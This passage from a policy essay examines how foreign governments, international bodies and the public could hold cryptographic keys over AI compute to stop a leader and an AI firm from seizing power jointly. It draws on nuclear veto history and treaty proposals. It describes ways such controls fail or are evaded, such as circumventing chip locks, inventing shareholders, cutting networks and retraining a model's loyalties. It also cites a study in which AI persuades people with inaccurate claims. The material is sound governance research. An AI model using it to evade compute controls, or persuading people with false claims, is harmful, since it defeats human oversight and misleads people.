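Britain lost its veto less than three years later. Arneson's *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State*, an American background paper on atomic relations with Britain, explains how the partnership had deteriorated. Britain wanted help building its own plutonium reactors, and President Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science. Britain was also accumulating more uranium than it could use, while the American program was running short.

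US senators who had learned of the veto wanted it gone. In November 1947, two of them met the under secretary of state, Robert Lovett, and the defense secretary, James Forrestal. Forrestal recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Lovett aimed to scrap the veto and move most of Britain's uranium to North America. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett did not achieve these aims. Only Americans were at the meeting, and the memorandum doesn't show whether anyone passed the threat on to the British. But Britain badly needed the money, and its negotiators could infer that keeping the veto might put the aid at risk.

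The British delegation arrived with orders not to give up any uranium, but went home midway through the talks for new instructions and came back ready to agree. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told a congressional committee in January that the clause on the bomb and the other "embarrassing political provisions" were gone. In return, Britain received some technical information, on terms he called "heavily loaded in our favor."

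In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. *Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup, 1950) reports that Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down didn't make it any better. American officials later asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

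The veto, once a signed right of consent, therefore became an unwritten promise of consultation, and one side denied that this was its policy. Secrecy made the change easier, because the British public couldn't object to losing a right it had never heard of, and American legislators resented a promise that a president had made without telling them.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

The Thor missiles gave Britain a veto that it could enforce. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), the United States supplied nuclear missiles for British crews to operate from British bases. The two governments would decide jointly whether to launch, and the warheads would stay in American custody. After the first five years, either side could end the agreement with six months' notice.

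Britain got more than a promise partly because of political pressure at home. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe how the Labour opposition and antinuclear campaigners pressed the government over its lack of control of American weapons in Britain. The government asked for terms that "would at least appear" to give it some physical control. When the defense minister presented the agreement to Parliament, he stressed that a launch would need a positive decision by both governments, "not military commanders" (Hansard, 1958).

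The two countries put this into practice with two keys. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Orders traveled to the bases through separate British and American channels. Britain eventually had 60 of the missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead.

The locks were imperfect. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Another officer told Twigge and Scott that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played," apparently to expose weaknesses. They think British crews could perhaps have bypassed the American key during a crisis. Bypassing the British key was virtually inconceivable, because only one American took part in each launch and everyone else on the site was British. Physical possession of the missiles therefore protected the British veto at least as well as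 the lock did.

The need to launch quickly also weakened the controls. The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the missiles, which would have delayed a launch by at least 24 hours. British intelligence then estimated that the country would have only about 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack. In May 1960 the two governments decided to leave the warheads on the missiles, ready to fire in 15 minutes. An American official had pointed out that it was hard to claim exclusive custody of a warhead mounted on another country's missile when the United States held only one of the keys. Keyholders over compute would face similar pressure to accept longer licenses and fewer signatures, so that AI stays ready to respond to an enemy.

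During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, 59 of the 60 missiles could be launched at 15 minutes' notice, according to Scott's *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan planned to offer to immobilize them to help the negotiations, but the Soviet Union backed down first. Britain never had to refuse an American request to launch in a crisis, so its veto was never tested the way a joint seizure of power would test a foreign government's key to AI compute.

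By then both countries had decided to retire the missiles. The United States announced in May 1962 that it would stop supporting them after October 1964 (*PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile*). Britain would then have had to pay for missiles that were too slow and exposed to survive a first strike, and in August the defense minister told Parliament that Britain would retire them during 1963 (Hansard, 1962). Britain kept its veto until the missiles were removed.

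The Thor veto lasted mainly because Britain controlled the missiles, the crews and the ground they stood on. It may also have lasted because the United States gave up so little by accepting it. Scott gives the American force during the crisis as nearly 1,500 bombers, some 300 long-range and submarine-launched missiles, and more than 4,000 other nuclear weapons. A British refusal would have grounded 60 missiles, and the United States could still have fought a nuclear war without them. The Quebec veto, by contrast, covered every American bomb, and Washington got rid of it as soon as it was inconvenient.

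These cases are discouraging for foreign keys over compute, because Washington tolerated a veto it could work around and removed one that might have constrained it. Under Forethought's plan, the data centers abroad resemble the Thor missiles, since the other founders could turn them off, but those in the United States resemble the bombs of 1945 unless the chips themselves need foreign signatures. Two cases don't establish a rule, though, and Britain in 1947 was bankrupt and negotiating alone. Eight founders with the chip industry behind them would be in a much stronger position if they negotiated together.

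### Leverage without a key

Foreign governments can also put pressure on the partners without holding any key. Forethought lists threats other countries could make to persuade the United States to join an international project. These include withholding chips and chip-making equipment, closing markets to American AI, forbidding their citizens to work on American projects, building a rival project, and, at the extreme, cyberattacks or strikes on data centers.

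The table gives rough judgments of how quickly the main ones would act. Most would not affect chips already installed.

| Lever | Who could use it | When the partners would feel it | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold chip-making equipment | The Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Months to years | None |
| Withhold finished chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Weeks to months | None, apart from replacements |
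| Close markets | The European Union and other large economies | Days to months | None in the host country |
| Cyberattack | States with advanced hacking units | Hours, after long preparation | Could stop them until someone repairs them |
| Military strike | A few states with long-range weapons | Hours to days | Could destroy them |

Cutting off supply, the option people mention most, might be too slow to stop a joint seizure of power, which could be over in months. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is Dutch, and it buys its mirrors from a German company, Zeiss. If ASML stopped shipping machines, existing factories would keep producing, though they would gradually need parts and service that only ASML provides. If TSMC stopped shipping chips, the firm and its government could still use the ones they had, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would remain useful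 for frontier work for roughly three or four years. The US government could also put pressure on both suppliers, because ASML depends on American components and TSMC has factories in Arizona that the government could take over.

Control over the chip supply would be far more useful before a joint seizure of power. Countries that make chips could refuse to ship any without a lock that needs foreign signatures. Cutting off supply works slowly, but refusing to sign would stop the new chips within days. Most installed chips wouldn't have locks for years, and the plan would work only if the suppliers agreed to it. Taiwan would have to take part, which is a reason to doubt Forethought's decision to leave it out of the founding group.

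Foreign governments can put pressure on an AI firm by threatening its access to their markets. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. These powers could deter a firm from making a pact with its government, and a demand for information could uncover one. But a withdrawal order has no force in an American data center, and the act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national-security purposes. The partners would describe most of their work as falling under that exemption. Losing European customers might also matter little to a chief executive who expected to share control of a superpower.

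Only sabotage or force could quickly stop chips that are already installed. A cyberattack on cooling or power systems could shut down a data center, and a missile could destroy one. A nuclear-armed state might answer either with war. MacAskill and Hadshar think that threats of war or of chip restrictions could restrain a leading country. A military threat from most US allies would be hard to believe, since they depend on American forces for their own defense. A cyberattack is more plausible, but the colluding firm and government would have the most capable AI and would presumably use it to find security flaws in their own systems first.

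Forethought argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining the project. That may be true of joining, but threats have to be more credible the later they come. Once a joint grab has begun, the partners would lose power by stopping, and quite possibly go to prison.

Bringing allies into the project could also weaken these outside checks. MacAskill and Hadshar note that a group of governments would have more military power than one government, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer countries outside with a reason to resist. If the firm and its government then won over enough of the other members, nobody outside would be strong enough to resist them. Something similar happens in *AI 2027*, where the government members of a committee stop acting as an outside check once they share responsibility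 for the project. Members would therefore do well to keep the right to withhold chips even after they receive keys.

### How allied governments could fail

The partners might be able to prevent a foreign refusal in advance, which the discussion so far has assumed they cannot do, because allies can be pressured without arresting anyone. American troops are stationed in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and all eight of the other founders trade heavily with the United States. A president could threaten all of them on the same day with tariffs or the withdrawal of troops.

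Pressure of this kind can affect several governments at once, and the six-of-nine rule is a weak protection against it. If pressure from Washington raised each government's chance of agreeing from 20 to 50 percent, the chance that at least five of the other eight would agree would rise from about 1 percent to 36 percent. Once some governments had given in, the rest would have less reason to hold out. Requiring eight of the nine founders to agree would greatly lower the risk, but it would also let any two countries block the project's legitimate work.

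Allies may also trade their consent, most obviously for access to the most capable AI, which a government might want badly if its own industry had fallen behind. Britain gave up its atomic veto in a settlement that brought it only a limited supply of technical information. A government might make such a trade without knowing what it was giving up. If it believed it was approving a longer license in exchange for cheaper access, the deal would look like ordinary trade diplomacy.

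Some leaders might share the aim. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multinational project, the figure was still 31 percent. In a comment on their note, Ebenezer Dukakis points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. If similar parties governed several founding countries at once, their keys could all fail together, for the same reason that a president's party might hand over a legislative committee's key. Dukakis recommends designing global governance to withstand as many simultaneous failures as possible, particularly correlated ones.

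This is a reason to choose holders who differ in their politics and their dependence on the host, even if they are less friendly to it. China would be the hardest to pressure into supporting a joint seizure of power in the United States. But it would also have reasons to refuse legitimate requests, and few Americans would accept its having a key. India, Brazil or a group of smaller states might be a better compromise, since they rely less on American protection than the proposed founders do and are not rivals for the lead in AI.

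If consent expires and has to be renewed, changes of government offer some protection. Nine democracies hold elections at different times, so a firm and government that had won over five foreign leaders would have to keep winning over their successors. But a successor can only reconsider consent she knows about, and Attlee inherited Churchill's without having heard of the atomic bomb. A treaty could require each country to share its key among several people, including an opposition leader, so that no prime minister could approve a request in secret.

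Foreign keyholders may still fail to notice a seizure of power in time to stop it. A foreign cabinet would see a license renewal request that cited national security, and much of the intelligence it could use to check that reason would come from the United States. The people who knew the reason was false would be engineers and officials inside the host country, who could go to prison for telling a foreign government about a classified program. A treaty could make it legal for them to warn an official keyholder. The host would have to agree to this while its government was still honest, and the agreement would help most if foreign staff were already working inside the data centers.

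## International bodies as keyholders

States could create an organization by treaty to hold a key and employ foreign staff inside the host's data centers. Those staff might notice a misuse that a foreign cabinet would miss. Whether the organization's key would stop a joint seizure of power depends on who decides how to use it. Most international bodies act only when their members agree, and the host would be a member.

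### Keys held by staff and keys held by member states

If member states hold the keys, each government decides for itself and the organization only counts their decisions. If the organization's staff hold a key, a director-general or panel of officials signs or refuses under rules the members agreed in advance.

If the staff of an international body hold a key, no single government can trade it away. A president who wanted an ally's consent could offer that ally trade or protection, but international officials have no trade deficit to reduce or border to defend. They also stay when governments change, so they would keep records that a new leader might not know about. Clement Attlee, for example, became prime minister without having heard of the atomic bomb. A permanent office could also employ engineers who understood the requests it received, which few foreign ministries can do.

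But the staff have no police or territory of their own. In December 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The staff also depend on governments for their jobs and budget. In 2002, the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to which it was the largest contributor. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back. If abstentions had counted as votes against dismissal, he would have kept his job by 50 votes to 48.

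A government can also keep posts empty. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until it had too few members to hear new cases in December 2019. This tactic would backfire against an office that issues expiring licenses, because the host's own chips would stop if nobody could sign the renewals. The greater danger is that the host gets the office's head replaced with someone compliant. Dismissing the head should therefore take more votes than the host could collect, and members should pay the office's budget years ahead.

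### Inspectors and chip suppliers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and share the benefits. It would begin by checking what companies publish, then add remote cryptographic checks and eventually visit data centers. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections.

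If the agency copied the IAEA's procedures, a board of member states would decide by majority, with no veto, whether a country was complying. The board could cut off a violator's technical assistance and recommend suspending the country's membership rights, which would require a two-thirds vote of the agency's general conference. Stronger measures would have to come from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The nuclear system is also easy to leave, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires most countries to accept IAEA inspections, lets a state withdraw with three months' notice.

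The nuclear inspection system is also weakest where a joint seizure of power would be most dangerous. The NPT does not require the five recognized nuclear powers to open their weapons programs to inspectors. The United States accepts some inspections voluntarily but excludes sites important to its national security. A similar exemption for AI would cover the clusters that a president and a firm were most likely to misuse. Even without an exemption, verification needs some participation from the country being monitored, as Scher and Thiergart note, and a government could withdraw as soon as it had something to hide. An inspection agency could still warn the other keyholders, which would be better than leaving foreign cabinets to rely on American intelligence.

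Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT. The states that make advanced chips would sell large numbers of them only to countries that complied with the agency's standards. Only a few states would need to take part, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country that left the agreement or broke its rules would lose access to new chips. Belfield argues that the loss would soon matter, because older chips quickly become uncompetitive.

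This would give the suppliers strong leverage over importers such as Saudi Arabia, but much less over the United States, which is itself a supplier and leads the export controls on which the agreement would build. The other suppliers could stop selling it chips, but the chips it already has would keep running. A later phase might change this. Belfield suggests that chips could need regular certificates from an outside party, mainly so that suppliers could disable smuggled ones. An international office in that role would hold a key to the host country's chips, whereas an American agency would give a president seizing power another tool.

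### The draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a full treaty to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. It is the most detailed proposal for international control of compute, and some of its provisions would constrain a joint seizure of power. It is unfair to judge the treaty as a defense against coups, though, because it was written for a different purpose.

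The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse, so each country would hold a start key over training in the other. Within 120 days, governments would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could watch it. Gathering the chips makes them easier for outsiders to monitor or disable, but also easier for the host to seize.

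An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, makes the main decisions by consensus. These include whether to inspect a suspected secret site, so an American president could block an inspection of an American site. The staff have a little independence. In an emergency, the director-general can tighten the limits on training at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

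Any member may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes, against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. Members don't need the council's consent to act, but the council reviews their actions afterward. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and use that time to give up its large clusters or disable them. A president and a chief executive who were about to seize power would be very unlikely to give that notice, so in practice other countries could only use force to stop them.

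A larger gap is that the draft restricts training models much more than running them. A firm could keep running an existing model in a monitored facility, and it could make the model loyal to the people seizing power without needing permission. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so 10²² operations could train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, which is probably more than enough to change its loyalties. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about a week. The draft also sensibly forbids using protective actions as a pretext for regime change, but foreign action to stop a coup could look like such a pretext.

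The draft's protections for whistleblowers would help more. Members would have to offer informants and their families asylum and safe passage, and nondisclosure agreements could not prevent informants from speaking. These protections cover people who report breaches of the treaty or serious risks of human extinction. One more clause could extend them to an engineer who learned that a firm and its government were planning to seize power.

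### How a veto can protect the violator

The UN Security Council has trouble restraining its five permanent members because it needs their consent. A substantive decision takes nine of the council's fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it could only recommend what countries should do.

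The United States had tried to avoid this problem in its 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy. In June its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and he wanted punishment for violators to be certain. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Under the plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and Soviet leaders expected America's friends to outvote them.

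Baruch was right that enforcement is worthless if a violator can veto it, but the United States made its offer when it could expect to win the votes. A host government with most of the world's AI compute would now be in the Soviet position, asked to give up a veto in a body where others might outvote it.

Requiring members to agree before a state's machines can keep running may avoid this problem, because a veto protects a violator only when members must agree to stop it. Suppose the host and four other states hold keys, and every license needs four of the five signatures. Any two of the other states could then stop the host's machines by refusing to sign, whatever the host does. The host could even keep a veto over every license, because withholding its signature could only turn machines off. A government might find this easier to accept than Baruch's plan, although it would still be giving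 other states the power to shut down its compute.

### Chip rules that only an international vote can change

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar arrangement. The firmware on flexHEG chips contains the rules and expires unless the owner installs an approved update. In the basic version, every "approver" must sign any change to the rules. The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one approver's position. Petrie and colleagues present such hardware as a substitute for the trusted third party that international agreements usually lack.

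A government that wanted to withdraw from the treaty could not loosen the rules on its existing chips on its own, so it would have to manufacture new ones without the mechanism. This would give others time to react, especially if the treaty had spread the supply chain so that no country could make advanced chips by itself. Petrie and colleagues consider it a major advantage that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon the agreement.

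A k-of-n vote could go further and impose new rules over the host's objection. The report on security applications predicts that major states would resist this, because the others might, for example, vote to slow down a type of chip that only one state uses. It adds that some people may want a large majority to have this power over a single state, as a defense against concentrated power.

Two details could undo the protection. The first is the rule for extending firmware that is about to expire. To keep one approver from using a veto as leverage over everyone else, the report considers letting any single approver extend the current version. If that approver were the host, it could keep its machines running under the old rules indefinitely, even secretly after agreeing to stricter ones. Requiring a majority of approvers would prevent this, unless the host could assemble one.

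The second is who can license a chip. To guard against abuse, the report suggests that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so that nobody could disable a country's chips unless all of those states agreed. This protects the host country's public from foreign blackmail, but not from their own government, which could sign its own licenses.

| Design | Who decides | How it enforces | Withdrawal | Could it stop the host? |
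|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency on the IAEA model | Majority of a board, with no veto | Reports to the Security Council | Three months' notice | No, but it could warn others |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Supplier states, using the agency's findings | Cuts off new chips | Loss of access to new chips | Slowly, if the other suppliers act |
| 2025 draft treaty | The US and China, by consensus | Inspectors refuse training runs, and members may use force | Twelve months' notice, with large clusters removed or disabled | Large training runs, yes; an existing model, only by force |
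| Voted chip rules | All approvers, or k of n | Chips stop when firmware expires | Only by making chips without the mechanism | Yes, while the locks hold, if it cannot renew alone |

### Reciprocal keys between rivals

China is probably the foreign keyholder least likely to join an American conspiracy. The report on security applications describes a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding licenses. A country falling behind could use this threat to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Scher and colleagues mention a blunter version as a possible addition to their proposed treaty. It would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's clusters.

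Rivals are hard to recruit because the partners can offer them little they could trust. Unlike many American allies, China does not depend on American troops, and a small group that ruled the United States with loyal AI would seriously threaten it. The group's promises would be worth little once it had secured power.

China would be hard to recruit, but it might join if the partners offered it a free hand over Taiwan. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies when they agreed to divide eastern Europe in August 1939. Germany broke that agreement within 22 months, which gives China good reason to distrust such an offer, but it might still accept.

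The same hostility makes a rival the holder most likely to abuse its key. China would have little reason to care whether Americans kept their democracy. It might approve the use of compute for a coup that it expected to weaken the United States, and deny compute to an honest president during a crisis over Taiwan. It could also ask for an end to export controls each time a license came up for renewal.

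The threat of retaliation would discourage this, but not equally on both sides. If the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China between 5 and 15 percent, the United States would lose at least five times as much computing power as China in a mutual shutdown. The report on security applications also warns that a keyholder could secretly find a way around the locks on its own chips, then refuse to renew everyone else's chips, leaving only its own running.

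A threshold rule could use a rival's independence without giving the rival a veto. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that China has a 5 percent chance of approving an illegitimate request and a 30 percent chance of blocking a legitimate one. A group of allies and an international office each have a 20 percent chance of approving the illegitimate request and a 5 percent chance of blocking the legitimate one. All three decide independently.

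| Consent needed besides the host's | Illegitimate request succeeds | Legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5% | 30% |
| Any two of China, the allies and the office | 5.6% | 3.1% |

Requiring any two of the three gives almost the same protection and blocks far fewer legitimate requests. The main weakness is again that the keyholders may not be independent, because pressure from Washington could sway the allies and the office together.

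The two sides might also break the agreement. The report on security applications includes a simple model of when that would pay. Let continued cooperation be worth 1 to each side and winning the AI race be worth *W*. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If an uncontrolled race has a probability *c* of ending in catastrophe, and the first side to cheat has a probability *p* of winning otherwise, cheating pays when

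*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is above 74 percent. The report concludes that a good agreement could be stable, because the other side would probably detect cheating before the cheater gained such a lead.

That conclusion treats each state as a single actor with a national interest. A president and a chief executive who expected to rule personally might value winning much more than their country would. If they put *W* at 3, they would expect to gain from cheating whenever their chance of winning was above 37 percent. An agreement that was stable between two ordinary governments could therefore fail if one of them came under the control of such leaders, the people the agreement most needs to restrain.

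### What the US–China talks contain

The United States and China are far from holding keys to each other's compute. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The reported terms include no limits on training, no inspections and no shared control over compute.

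Scher and colleagues sketch six stages toward safe superintelligence. Secure channels between officials come in the second stage and a treaty in the fourth. Such a channel might help the US and Chinese governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack. It would do little against a joint seizure of power, because it connects one executive branch to another. If China learned of a plot in Washington and used the channel to ask about it, the question might go to one of the plotters.

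### Could the international holder seize power itself?

An international body that could stop the world's largest data centers would be worth capturing, so it might create the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarians could misuse parts of their treaty, such as centralized compute and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies, might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable argument for having some controls, but it does not show that one central office is safer than keys spread among several independent holders.

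A better reply is that officials who withhold licenses can stop other people's AI but do not gain any AI workers or soldiers of their own. They could still extort concessions, though the baseline of permanently allowed computing proposed for flexHEG would limit how much.

Permitting training selectively is more dangerous than refusing it. The draft treaty lets its director-general exempt activities from the training limits, subject to a veto by either council member. Scher and colleagues intend these exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but a captured office could create a monopoly by approving only one country's frontier training. The obvious safeguard is a rule that licenses must treat all countries alike. According to the report on security applications, such a principle is hard to write precisely enough for a chip to enforce, so people would have to judge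 whether the office was being fair.

A council of two would also let the American and Chinese leaders, if they made a pact, rewrite the treaty by consensus and decide together who in the world might train advanced AI. The draft requires the technical body to share all its information with both governments, so its staff could not keep anything from them. Scher and colleagues leave room for more members and note that a small council can act faster. Each new member with a veto would make the treaty slower to amend, but the two leaders would also have to win over one more government.

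## The public as keyholder

However many governments share the keys to AI compute, a few dozen officials would decide how to use them, and a president could approach each of them. Popular holding would give keys to millions of ordinary people, too many to bribe or arrest one by one. But that many people can act together only through shared systems, such as an electoral register, a vote count and a telephone network. A firm and a government that controlled those systems could block all the holders from using their keys at once.

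### Four ways to give the public a key

| Form | Who holds what? | What counts as consent? | How long does a decision take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | All voters share one key | A majority of the votes cast | Months |
| Assembly chosen by lot | About 100 randomly chosen people share one key | A majority or two-thirds of the members | Days if it is already sitting, otherwise months |
| Mass key shares | Each of several million people has a cryptographic key | Enough signatures, or too few objections | Hours to days |
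| Mass ownership | Each shareholder has votes in the AI firm | A majority of votes, which may not be a majority of owners | Weeks to a year |

Switzerland, which holds more national referendums than any other country, gives opponents of a new federal law 100 days to collect the 50,000 signatures that force a vote. The vote usually follows some months later. That is fast enough to decide a question such as whether the police may use AI-controlled robots at all, but too slow to renew a license that expires every week.

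An assembly chosen by lot can study a question that most voters have no time for. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends on their country's abortion law before recommending a change. A lottery also makes it unlikely that a minority will hold most of the seats. If 30 percent of the public support a president's plan, the chance that a majority of 100 randomly chosen people support it is about one in 100,000. But if 30 members already agree with the president, he needs to bribe or frighten only 21 more. Drawing a new assembly for every decision would leave him less time to do this, though it would also leave less time to brief the members.

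With mass key shares, each person has a signing key on a phone or a card, and some holders can live abroad. The cryptography is feasible, since the Ethereum blockchain already combines signatures from hundreds of thousands of keys. A start key might need signatures from 30 percent of ten million holders every week, so the data centers would stop as soon as people lost interest. A more practical design would assume consent and count objections. Since the chips' owner could block a stop message, the objections would have to go to another keyholder, who would refuse to sign the next license if enough people objected. This would work only if that keyholder was outside the partners' control and willing to act on the count.

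### Bostrom's plan for worldwide ownership

The most developed case for mass ownership is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments around the world.

In Bostrom's example, the company has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares. The company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C shares to key parties as founders. Bostrom says the numbers are only an illustration and that votes and profits should ideally both be spread widely.

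Shares with extra votes can easily cancel out wide ownership. Suppose the public owns a billion Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders own 10 million Class C shares with 1,000 votes each. The founders would own 1 percent of the shares but have 91 percent of the votes.

Bostrom would encourage foreign governments and their citizens to invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any single country. This would keep one foreign rival from dominating the company. He doesn't suggest a similar limit for the host country. A limit on shares also does little to limit control if one share can carry a thousand times as many votes as another.

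He defends the plan partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that a company anyone can invest in would exclude fewer people than a US government project, which would leave out 95.8 percent of the world's population. He concedes that wealth is very unequal and that people in poor countries would have little influence. He also notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. A president who wanted the owners' consent might therefore need to persuade only a few fund managers.

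### A stop key for ten million shareholders

Suppose an AI company has ten million shareholders and gives each of them one objection, however many shares they own. If 5 percent of them, or 500,000 people, object within 48 hours, an outside keyholder must refuse to renew the company's licenses. The number of objections depends on how many shareholders still have a working key, hear about the danger in time, believe it is real, and act.

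Made-up values of 80, 50, 40 and 40 percent give 10,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 640,000 objections. That is enough, but a modest drop in any one value would leave too few for the key to work.

| What changes | Objections | Enough to stop the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 640,000 | Yes |
| Only 30% hear in time | 384,000 | No |
| Only 30% of those who hear believe it | 480,000 | No |
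| Only 25% of the believers act | 400,000 | No |
| Only 59% still have a working key | 472,000 | No |

The last row shows the result after five years if a tenth of the remaining holders lose their keys each year and nobody replaces the keys. The company could issue new ones, but whoever issues them could also create keys under invented identities.

Protest turnout gives some idea of how hard it would be to reach 5 percent. Harvard Kennedy School (2025) reports an estimate that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on June 14, 2025. That was about 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the US population, even though organizers had announced the date well in advance. Pressing a button is much easier than marching, so 5 percent is possible, but only if the public is already paying attention.

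A lower threshold would make the key easier to use but easier to misuse. Even with a 5 percent threshold, a political party supported by a fifth of the shareholders could stop the data centers if a quarter of its supporters objected. A hacker who stole 500,000 keys could do the same. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. After several false alarms, fewer shareholders would believe the next warning.

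The count is also slow compared with a coup. Counting would take two days, and the current license could then run for up to another week, giving the partners up to nine days. South Korea's lawmakers had only a few hours to stop martial law.

### The register, the count and the network

The example so far assumes that someone honest runs the system. In a joint seizure of power, the firm would keep the list of shareholders and the government would keep the identity records used to check it. If they added five million fictitious shareholders, the 5 percent threshold would rise to 750,000 people, and 640,000 objections would no longer be enough.

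They could also cancel real keys. In 2017, Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards after researchers found a flaw in the cards' chips. This was a sensible response to a real danger, but a dishonest government could falsely claim a similar flaw when it wanted to disable the public's keys.

Cryptography protects the vote count better than it protects the voter register. Some voting systems let each voter check that the published total includes her vote without revealing how she voted, but they cannot make the contest fair. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the president of France, dissolved the legislature by force on December 2, 1851, and less than three weeks later he asked voters to approve the coup. Leading opponents were in prison or exile and the press was censored. The official result was 92 percent in favor.

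The network the public would use to respond is the easiest target. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access in the country for about five days during mass protests. If a key works by counting objections, silence amounts to consent, so a two-day shutdown would be enough to defeat it.

Shareholders abroad would still be connected, but if they made up half of the ten million, they would supply only 320,000 objections under the original assumptions, which is too few. The rule could instead let 5 percent of either half stop the machines, so 250,000 foreign objections would be enough. Foreigners could then shut down the host country's compute without any of its citizens' support.

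### How well AI persuades

The partners might not need to tamper with the vote if they could change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

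| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

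The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting each participant give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

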